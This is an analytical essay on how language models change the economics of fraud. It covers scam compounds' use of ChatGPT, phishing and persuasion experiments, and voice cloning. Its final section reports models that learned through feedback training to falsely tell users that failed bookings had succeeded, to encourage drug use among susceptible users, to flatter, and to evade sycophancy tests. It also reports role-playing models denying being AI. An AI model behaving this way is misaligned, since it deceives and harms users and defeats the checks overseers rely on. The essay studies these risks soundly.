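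They also argued that many more people would fall for a subtle and flexible fraudster than would believe in a Nigerian king with a billion dollars to give away. In Herley's terms, *C* falls and *d* rises, and both changes favour targeting more people. The article was a forecast and offered no data.

It also assumed that the cheap worker would be competent. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines whether the models that companies host online can supply the labour for a profitable advance-fee scam. A model can fail at this without refusing, by appearing to follow its instructions throughout the conversation but never taking the buyer's money. A fraudster who relied on such a model would have a low *C* but also a low *t*.

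### Have opening messages become more plausible?

Phone scams increasingly open without an absurd story for a sceptical reader to recognise. A wrong-number scam, for example, starts with a friendly text apparently meant for someone else. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Butler et al., 2026) draws on 175,430 scam exchanges that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that push the reader to click a link. Romance scams grew fastest, at about 168% a year.

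These openers are also written simply enough that few people would struggle to read them. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of suspicious texts reported in Britain, scored messages on the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. Wrong-number texts scored 3.9 and texts from a supposed son or daughter scored 4.6, while fake parcel notices scored as high as 8.3.

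Cheaper conversation should produce this pattern, but LLMs may not be the cause. Reddit users posted screenshots of 475 wrong-number scams in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and low-paid or coerced workers could account for much of the early growth. The growth rates are also probably too high, because the first year of data covers only seven months and more people may have started posting screenshots. Lu and Butler cannot tell how much of the increase is due to LLMs.

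Some fraudsters still use the old filter. One script in the same collection promises the reader fame and $50 million for joining the Illuminati, then asks for an advance fee.

Other fraudsters may filter their victims at a later stage. Job scammers typically pose as recruiters from well-known companies and take interested people through what looks like an interview or onboarding before asking for a "refundable" fee (*Anansi*, 2026). This process builds trust and also lets people who would never pay drop out before the fraudster reveals where to send the money. Screening people this way would be expensive with human staff, but an LLM could do it cheaply.

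Email has changed less. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that AI was writing more than half of spam emails. The study's lead author said that attackers mainly used it to remove typos and grammatical errors "rather than altering attack strategies". Cleaner prose probably still loosens the filter a little, because clumsy English puts some readers off.

### Has targeting become more personal?

Fraudsters could personalise far more than they seem to. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people during a university's phishing-awareness training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, wrote a short profile of the person and composed a message to fit, for about three cents. Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.9% for generic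 emails and 24.2% for emails personalised by a human.

However, not everyone who clicks will pay. Personalisation may attract more people who will pay but also more who never will, so it suits a fraudster who can tolerate these false positives.

The phishing emails in circulation look much cruder. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared LLM-written emails with real phishing emails reported from September 2023 onwards. Even the real emails classed as targeted scored 8.6% for personalisation, while the LLM-written ones scored between 75% and 92%. Some of the real emails are now three years old, so the gap may have narrowed. Still, it suggests that a technique can be cheap and effective for some time before most criminals adopt it.

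### Are fraudsters reaching a wider range of victims?

The best available figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It identified scam operations that had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency and compared them with the rest. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations took an average of $3.2 million each and received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with $719,000 and 3.89 for the others. ForkLog gives their daily takings as $4,838 and $518, which works out to about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked operations and $133 for the others. The AI-linked operations therefore earned more by collecting many more payments of about the same size.

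Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* quotes Chainalysis as seeing signs of "potentially broader victim reach". That reading is reasonable, but one victim can make many transfers, and large operations may simply be the ones that buy AI tools. Fraudsters who used free AI tools, or paid for them by card, would also have been in the comparison group.

However, Chainalysis also found that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to Investment Executive, and the company took this as a sign of better targeting. If fraudsters had mainly been adding victims with small savings, the average should have fallen. The new average is also hard to reconcile with transfers of about $135, so the two sets of figures presumably come from different samples or use different kinds of average. We can't tell from these figures whether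 fraudsters now give people with little money the patient attention that Norfleet got.

### What the simple model leaves out

Herley's equation uses a single value of *G* for all victims, although some lose their savings and others lose $50. The extra people whom a plausible message attracts may well be warier and pay less, but this matters little once conversation is cheap. In the worked example, the 40 extra victims would each have to bring in almost $5,000 to justify their cost if a false positive costs $20, but only about $50 if it costs 20 cents.

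Detection should matter more, because an operation that contacts more people gives filters and investigators more evidence. For email, the direct cost of detection looks small. The 2024 phishing researchers assumed that spam filters would block an overused domain after about 100 emails and that a new one cost about $1, which adds about a cent per message. Filters also may not penalise a plausible opening. When Lu and Butler's team asked four LLMs to identify scam texts, the models most often missed wrong-number messages.

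The Chainalysis figures offer weak evidence that higher-volume operations end sooner. The AI-linked operations took in about nine times as much per day as the others but only about four and a half times as much in total, so they may have lasted about half as long, perhaps because they attracted attention sooner. Averages like these cannot establish either point.

A false positive can also lose the fraudster a mule account, meaning someone else's bank account that he uses to move stolen money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models fraudsters' LLMs talking to baiting agents, which are LLMs that pose as victims. The baiting agent tries to keep the conversation going until the fraudster reveals a mule account. The defenders then report the account, and he has to replace it. In the simulations, fraud became unprofitable once a large enough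 share of respondents were baiting agents.

Baiting agents give an automated fraudster a reason to keep filtering. In the worked example, if 2% of false positives were baiting agents and each cost the fraudster a $500 account, the average false positive would cost $10.20, and the implausible message would again be the better choice.

In 2012, Herley proposed flooding fraudsters with fake victims, at a time when wasting their time was enough to hurt them. Lost time would hardly hurt a fraudster who has an LLM write his messages, so a baiting agent now has to get something from him that he cannot replace cheaply. Real fraudsters do keep talking to these agents. *Send to which account?* (2025) tested one, and the average exchange lasted 12.2 turns over almost 11 days.

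Getting the money out also takes work. The 2024 phishing researchers had no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment, so they used conversion rates from lawful marketing. At American wages, they estimated that fully automated phishing would lose about $11 an hour at the lowest conversion rate and make about $310 an hour at the highest. They left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledged made phishing look more profitable than it is.

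Laundering can affect the choice of message in two ways. If launderers charge a percentage, *G* falls, but the plausible message still earns more when conversation is cheap. If they can handle only a fixed number of payments, victims beyond that number add no income. In the worked example, with a limit of 50 payments, the plausible message would earn about $98,000 and the implausible one about $100,000, even if each false positive costs only 20 cents. So the earlier prediction that the bottleneck will move to extracting and moving the money depends on how fast laundering capacity can grow.

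Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks that specialise in this work handled $16.1 billion of it, and they grew from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800.

Even so, reported losses have grown more slowly than reported scam messages. Satyam and colleagues cite FBI figures in which losses to online crime rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. They also cite Federal Trade Commission figures in which consumers' reported fraud losses rose from $12 billion to $15.9 billion. Conversational scams in the Reddit collection roughly doubled each year. The difference fits the predicted bottleneck at the payment stage, but the comparison is loose because posting a screenshot takes far less effort than reporting a loss to the government.

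## Which parts of the con do fraudsters now hand to AI, and with what effect?

The best evidence on how criminals divide work between people and AI comes from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Many of them run romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds a close relationship with someone by text over several weeks and then steers them to a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations and with five victims. Of the former workers, 115 had been junior scammers, most of them trafficked into the job, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

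The work starts with a text to a "wrong number" or a message from a fake dating profile. Over the first few conversations, junior operators find out the person's age, job, family background, hobbies and investment experience, and their team decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep raising doubts. The rest get frequent messages for weeks or months from an invented friend or admirer. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. She explained that most men wouldn't ask many questions about that business, and that it made her look as if she didn't need their money.

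Once the victim trusts this person, the junior operator has to hand the case to senior staff, who introduce the investment platform. The victim makes a small profit and can often withdraw it, then comes under pressure to invest much more. Victims who try to withdraw the larger sum face invented fees, a frozen account or a "system error".

### Who does the roper's job now

Most of this matches the big con that Furey's gang played on Norfleet in 1919.

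| Classic con | Romance-baiting scam | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roper | Junior operators, who find the victim and build trust | LLMs translate, polish and draft messages, and write some opening texts |
| Inside man | Senior operators, who take over and get the money | Insiders consider this work too important to automate |
| Big store | A fake investment platform | None needed, since copies are cheap |
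| Convincer | Small early profits, often with real withdrawals | None needed |

The big store had become cheap to set up without LLMs. The Denver gang needed rooms, a blackboard and a crowd of shills to stage one. Fraudsters can now use a copy of an investment site instead. A man trafficked to a compound in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that such a copy cost a little over $200 on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, with versions for laptop, tablet and phone.

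The roper's job, by contrast, has grown. Hamlin spent two days on Norfleet and then played no further part. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, which left about 40 people to extract the money, launder it, run the computers and manage everyone else. The 87% figure comes from floor plans that survivors drew and staffing data that personnel staff confirmed. It describes only one division, and other compounds may divide the work differently.

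Fraudsters working by text can also hide their division of labour from the victim. Norfleet met his roper and his inside man as separate people, and Spencer could pose as a fellow investor because he never asked for the money himself. By text, several operators can take turns behind one name, so the victim may think that a single friend has been there throughout.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators asked it to polish rough drafts and to write replies to victims' messages. They could write to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages they did not speak. Operators also routinely made short video calls using face-swapping software, so that the person on screen matched the photographs.

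Other uses were less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described LLM-written opening texts, shared collections of instructions that had worked well, or trials in which one operator used an LLM to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported an LLM running the whole trust-building stage alone.

In these accounts, AI mostly makes the roper faster and more fluent, but a person still sends the messages. Insiders said this is mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than model access. Compounds lower labor costs further and keep workers in debt by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities; one man said he had been billed for "breathing seaside air".

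Senior people keep the last stage because an error there can waste weeks of preparation, and because the operator has to answer unexpected objections while managing the fake platform and the route for the stolen money. Money is not the reason, although automating such a short stage with so few staff would save little. Their continued role fits the earlier prediction that the bottleneck would move to extracting and moving money. However, the insiders were reporting their bosses' reasons for not trusting automation, and those bosses may be wrong about what an LLM can do.

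Gressel and colleagues still expect full automation of the trust-building stage, because model access is getting cheaper, raids make large buildings full of workers risky, and syndicates will copy rivals who profit from automation. These incentives are real, but the interviews don't establish that full automation is "inevitable", as the researchers call it. The cost comparison dates from 2024 and 2025 and may already be outdated.

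The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the 34 out of 34 result does not show that every compound uses ChatGPT. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. Still, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes some separate support, from a Reuters journalist who found people abducted into scam compounds and forced to use LLMs on their targets.

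### The seven-day experiment

To test whether an LLM could do the roper's work by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. They asked each volunteer to exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an LLM. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each stranger tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

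Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. They trusted the LLM more, based on an average of three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if people trusted both partners equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection. The LLM also scored higher on reliability, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people felt close to the LLM than that they thought it dependable, though both presumably matter to someone deciding whether to hand over their savings.

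More people also installed an app when the LLM asked them to, about 46% (roughly ten people) compared with 18% (roughly four) for the human partner.

Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the LLM. One described it as "a very good listener", and another said its company was "almost addictive". It made some glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but people accepted its apology for being forgetful. When Luis Ramos got a name wrong in 1905, the reader had the mistake on paper and would have waited days for any excuse. In a live chat, the excuse can follow within a minute.

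### How much does the experiment prove?

The numbers are so small that a few people could change the result. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in app installations significant, but every participant was paired with both the human and the LLM, so the test depends on how many people installed only one of the two apps. If ten people installed the LLM's app and four installed the human's, an exact test for paired data would give a p-value below 5% only if all four had also installed the LLM's. With any less overlap, the result would be suggestive at best.

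The human partner also suggested a puzzle app, while the LLM suggested a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Most of the volunteers had university degrees, and some may have had more use for a productivity app. The trust scores are the better evidence because they don't have this problem.

The human partners were people from the lead author's university with six hours of training, not scammers. A real operator may have months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota, so the LLM's lead would probably be smaller against a compound's own staff. The LLM may also have gained from being available whenever a volunteer felt like talking, which would help a fraudster but has little to do with skill at winning trust.

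Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out, citing lack of time or interest. Because each person who stayed rated both partners, the dropouts are less likely to bias the comparison than they would be with two separate groups. They matter more for the absolute rates, which would fall from 46% to about 31% for the LLM and from 18% to about 13% for the human if none of the ten would have installed anything. Volunteers were also told to chat every day, so the study skipped the point at which most real targets stop replying, and installing a free app is a much smaller favour than sending money.

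The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now several generations old. Current models should be better at keeping track of a week-long conversation, although their developers may have made them harder to misuse.

Overall, this is good evidence that an LLM could pass as a friendly stranger for a week among educated adults who had no reason to suspect it, but much weaker evidence that the LLM was better than a professional. Even so, a syndicate would have reason to use an LLM that only matched a trafficked worker as soon as it cost less.

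### Why filters miss a friendly fraud

Gressel and colleagues also tested three tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta that developers use to screen conversations for harmful content. Sending victims' real messages to outside companies would have been unethical, so the researchers had an LLM write 250 seven-day conversations covering first contact and trust-building. Specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for accuracy.

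None of the three tools correctly detected a scam. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or less, but the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake. One flag classed a tease about somebody's awkwardness as harassment.

Meta's tool did much better on other frauds. It flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands, and 75.6% of scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid. It could recognise fraud from telltale wording, but trust-building contains none, and the three tools examined only one message at a time, so there was little for them to detect. A tool that followed the whole relationship might detect intimacy growing quickly, followed by a request for money. By then a senior operator may have taken over, in which case the LLM's developer would never see the request.

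Developers have the same difficulty when they look for criminals among their own users, because a scammer who asks for a warmer translation of a good-morning message looks much like anyone with a partner abroad. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and they describe similar work by Anthropic. Such figures include only the users a company caught.

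### Phishing: is the LLM as good as a person?

Phishing trials measure only whether a person clicks a link, which is narrower than a con. But they use larger groups, and some include human writers for comparison.

For their trial on older people, Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent 268 LLM-written emails, up to three per person, and 12 volunteers (about 11%) clicked a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

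Nobody in that trial received a human-written email, so it doesn't show whether the LLM made the emails more effective. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, with 101 participants in four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic emails, 54% for personalised emails from human experts, 54% for fully automated personalised emails, and 56% for automated ones that a person had checked. The paper is the journal version of the 2024 study of phishing costs, so the models in it are older than the date suggests.

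In the much larger university trial by Czybik and colleagues, people got more than twice the LLM's click rate. The models probably account for some of the difference. Czybik and colleagues used only freely available models on their own computers, as a cautious criminal might, and did little to tune them. Heiding's groups also had only about 25 people each, so the true click rates could differ considerably in either direction despite the exact tie at 54%.

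In the larger trial, click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information about them, so a fuller profile did not always produce a better lure. Vincente Olivier seems to have reached a similar conclusion when he kept his letters general.

### Getting people to hand over money

For ethical reasons, no experiment can measure how well an LLM steals. A fundraising study comes closer than the phishing trials because its participants gave up real money after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus, then had them chat with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Afterwards, participants could donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children, for which the fundraisers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000.

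People who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than that same comparison group. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts. The median conversation lasted ten minutes.

The charity was genuine and the money was a small windfall, so persuading people to donate it is very different from persuading them to empty a retirement account. But the result does show that the AI's advantage in persuasion carried over to decisions about money. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision. That would not help a fraud victim much, because the fraudster only needs the effect to last until the payment goes through.

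The same researchers ran larger experiments on political opinions, which suggest why the AI did so well. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When they limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

A romance-baiting operator has to keep the AI's replies to human length and speed, because a 300-word reply in under a second would reveal that no person wrote it. This removes the AI's main advantage over the best human persuaders, but it could still be more persuasive than the workers in scam compounds, who are not championship debaters. The coached debaters, whom the slowed-down AI matched, moved opinions by roughly 10 percentage points, while ordinary people moved them by about 5. The comparison is rough because it crosses two experiments, but it fits the result in which an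 LLM texting like a person did better than people with six hours of training. A fraudster who openly offers a chatbot, such as a fake customer-service assistant, could let it run at full speed.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Schneier and Raghavan guessed in 2023 that a model's tendency to invent facts would not hinder a fraudster, and these results support that guess.

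### Voices

Fraudsters can now use AI to imitate a relative's voice in the grandparent scam, in which a caller claims to be a family member who needs money immediately because of an emergency. Previously, the caller had to hope that a bad line and the listener's fear would hide the difference in voice.

Evidence on whether people can spot synthetic speech is weak but discouraging. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners heard 16 short openings of scam calls, half in AI voices and half in human ones, with the same scripts. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence.

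A score below 50% suggests that listeners were relying on misleading cues. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the scripts for the human and AI voices contained the same "ums". A person reading an "um" from a page may well sound less natural than software. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so other voices might give quite different results.

The AI voices in the experiment were also generic. In a grandparent scam, the listener is trying to tell whether the caller is her grandson, and she may never consider that the voice could be a machine's. Knowing his voice well could help her notice a fake, but fear and the expectation of hearing him could make her miss it. The experiment does not test either effect.

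### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's report on online crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, people filed 22,364 such complaints and reported losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Dividing the AI-related losses by the FBI's totals for each type of crime gives the following shares.

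| Type of fraud | All reported losses | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to divert a payment) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| All online crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

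Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Some of it uses AI-generated videos in which celebrities and executives seem to endorse a scheme, so a famous person appears to play the shill. Emergency calls with cloned voices account for a little over $5 million, or less than 1% of the AI-related total. They may be a much larger share of the cases, because the caller can only ask for what a family can send that day.

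The average AI-related complaint reported a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap probably reflects the mix of frauds rather than an effect of AI. A fifth of the AI-related complaints concerned investments, where losses averaged about $145,000. Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud averaged $117,000 across all complaints, including those that didn't mention AI.

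The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so it must have missed many cases. According to PPC Land, the FBI attributed much of the $7.2 billion lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia, where all 34 insiders interviewed about AI used ChatGPT daily. If they were at all typical, LLMs helped to write the messages behind far more than $632 million of losses. The rule could also wrongly include cases where AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as a fake "AI trading program".

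Surveys can count victims who never filed a complaint. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) questioned 5,173 American adults and estimated that scammers took money from 15.1 million adults in 2025, or 6% of the adult population. It put the total loss at about $68 billion, with a plausible range of $33 billion to $114 billion. Victims or members of their households said that 12% of the scams had involved AI or a deepfake. If the same share applies to the 15.1 million victims, about 1.8 million people would have lost money to AI-related scams that year, some 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI.

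The 1.8 million is a rough estimate, calculated by taking 12% of 15.1 million, both Gallup figures. The 12% is based on 472 scams and has a margin of error of about five points, so the estimate could be anywhere from roughly 1 million to 2.6 million. The 12% also covers scams on other members of the household, who are not counted in the 15.1 million.

Much of the gap between Gallup's count and the FBI's comes from underreporting, since victims had reported only 7% of the scams to federal law enforcement. But the share of scams involving AI also differs, at 12% in the survey and 2% in the complaints. Gallup asked people directly whether AI was involved, while the FBI relied on them to mention it. A direct question helps people remember, and probably also leads some to guess.

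### Why victims often cannot tell

In most of the uses that insiders described, the victim sees no sign of AI. An operator asks ChatGPT to translate a message and sends the result himself, so the victim is writing to a person who appears to write good English. One woman told Gallup about a caller who claimed to have her missing cat at an emergency vet and to need more than $780 for surgery. She said every question she asked got "the perfect answer". The caller could have been an experienced swindler, or someone reading from a script or from an LLM's suggestions, and she could not have told which from what she heard.

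Asking a chat partner whether they are an AI does not settle the question either. Gressel and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were playing a human character, asking five versions of the question 20 times each. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was an AI. One volunteer in the seven-day experiment asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him.

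After the experiment, the researchers told the volunteers that one partner had been an LLM, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. However, guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained some real clues. The volunteers could also compare two partners and knew that exactly one was an LLM, whereas fraud victims usually have one correspondent and nobody tells them afterwards whether it was an LLM.

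In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and PPC Land reports that 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed.

Better detection would give a more accurate count of frauds that involved AI, but it would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because the compounds were already taking large sums before their workers had ChatGPT. Estimating AI's share would require comparing similar operations with and without LLMs, and only the syndicates have the records to do that.

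## Can a con arise without a con artist?

In the scam compounds, people decide to take someone's money and use an LLM to help them do it. A chatbot can also mislead its users when nobody has planned to cheat them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to book him a flight. The booking system returns an error that he can't see, the chatbot tells him the flight is booked, and he gives the conversation a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated ratings like this one. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, though nobody had instructed it to lie.

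The man trusted the chatbot, relied on a false statement and will bear the consequences at the airport, much as Norfleet did in Texas after trusting Furey. But Furey knew he was deceiving Norfleet, and it is unclear whether a model has any such knowledge. Writers on fraud and manipulation deal with this difference in different ways, and so assign responsibility differently.

### Does fraud need a guilty mind?

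If a con requires a deceiver, the booking chatbot has merely malfunctioned. Criminal law gives this view some support. Fraud statutes often do little more than prohibit fraud, because a detailed list of banned schemes would show swindlers what was still legal. Buell (2006) argues in *Novel Criminal Fraud* that courts therefore judge new kinds of scheme partly by the accused's "consciousness of wrongdoing", meaning he knew that his conduct violated prevailing norms.

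In one of Buell's examples, a seller knows that sellers customarily disclose a certain defect but says nothing about it, letting the buyer assume there is none. A chatbot that doesn't mention a failed booking misleads customers in a similar way, because they expect a booking service to tell them. Unlike the chatbot, the seller knows the custom and chooses to break it.

On this view, the man at the airport has the same kind of complaint as someone whose deposit was recorded wrongly by a cash machine. The company may owe him compensation, but it has not defrauded him. Its staff could become guilty of fraud later if they learned that the chatbot hid errors and they kept it running because the ratings were good. Buell was writing about human offenders such as company executives, so applying his test to an AI company is an inference.

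Intent is hard to establish even in people. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Braucher on Scams, Literature, and Behavioral Economics*, Braucher found this problem in Poe, Melville and Twain, who wrote about swindlers whose states of mind are often impossible to discern behind a respectable appearance. However, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that most American law on deceptive trading does not require proof of intent, although courts still treat intent as important evidence. Market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

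### Should it depend on who profits?

Another approach is to judge an arrangement by how it works and who gains from it, rather than by anyone's state of mind. Goffman counted disappointed customers of honest restaurants and large stores as marks, along with the victims of swindlers. The important difference he saw was that a gang can leave town, while a store has to stay and pacify the people it has disappointed.

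Braucher and Orbach define scamming broadly enough to include institutions. In the abstract reprinted in *The Origins of the Confidence Man* (2015), they call it the exploitation of "predictable imperfect decisions for profit", aided by persuasion tricks. A company could do this without any one employee having planned it, if each department kept whatever raised its figures. They list institutional scammers among the things that make scams hard to think about, and suggest that industry standards might help identify them.

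This definition makes the company responsible if it profits from its users' mistakes and could change the product, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. But it seems too broad, since a grocer who puts sweets beside the till also profits from predictable bad decisions. It is also too narrow, because a chatbot that encourages someone to give up a good job may do serious harm without making anyone richer.

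### Should it depend on what training rewards?

AI researchers often define deception by what a system tends to cause. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on the study of deceptive signals in animals. A harmless hoverfly that looks like a wasp deceives birds in this sense without planning to.

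Carroll, Chan and their colleagues give the fullest account of how this might work for manipulation. They describe four things a definition might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A model has an incentive to do whatever increases its reward in training. The researchers suggest checking for an incentive to influence people by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the model's action to its reward that passes through a person's mind. The booking chatbot has such a path because its statement changes what the user believes, which changes his rating, and the rating is the reward. A model rewarded for predicting tomorrow's temperature has no such path because the temperature doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

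An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since training may never produce it. A model can also pick up manipulative habits from novels and internet text without being rewarded for them. Carroll and colleagues therefore use "intent" for cases in which a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They describe a way to look for intent without examining the system's internal workings: change what its actions lead to and see whether it adapts. For instance, if users of the booking chatbot could see the error message, a system seeking good ratings should stop denying the error and try something else.

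Manipulation differs from persuasion in being covert. People who know that someone is trying to change their minds can resist or agree. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and adds that manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make judgements. Harm is harder to define, because changing someone's beliefs can help them. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, for example, has to change the student's beliefs to be useful.

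Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers. Under their approach, a company would be responsible as soon as it chose a reward that manipulation could increase, even if no user had yet been harmed. This approach is the most useful for predicting what AI systems will do, because researchers can change a reward and observe the result. It is less useful for deciding whom to punish, because almost any reward that depends on human approval could favour some manipulation.

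### What models learn from users' approval

Williams and colleagues tested this directly in four settings. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users played by other LLMs. The simulated users gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

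| Setting | What simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | Having done it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

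The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The political setting produced an extreme form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers saw similar results with Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Not every user wants encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran another version of the therapy experiment in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice.

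A simplified example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users like only encouragement, the other 980 like only sound advice, and each thumbs-up counts as 1 and each thumbs-down as −1. A model scores 960 if it gives everyone sound advice, −960 if it encourages everyone, and 1,000 if it encourages only the 20 and gives the others sound advice. The advantage shrinks with fewer susceptible users, but targeting them never lowers the score as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

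A human fraudster must put in labour or give up some replies to screen his targets, whereas this model learned to screen as a by-product of training. The task was easy because susceptible users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. However, the researchers report that the result held even without these hints, so the model could learn to use other clues.

Standard tests missed much of the change. Tests of sycophancy typically check whether a model shifts its answers towards an opinion the user has stated. After the therapy training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no different from before. An average over ordinary conversations will barely change when one user in fifty is harmed, especially if the test conversations lack the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

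The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good, sometimes while proposing to deceive him. Goffman's con men also justified themselves, on the grounds that the mark was a fool who wanted dishonest gains and lacked the skill to get them. But a con man can lie about his motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply. Williams and colleagues therefore decline to treat this reasoning as proof of intent.

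The experiment did not produce a whole con. The model learned from conversations in which it spoke only once or twice. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour was no worse than with one or two. So the study shows how a reward can lead a model to make false statements and select victims, but not how it can lead a model to build trust patiently before making a large request.

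### The GPT-4o update

A milder case affected real users a few months later, in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

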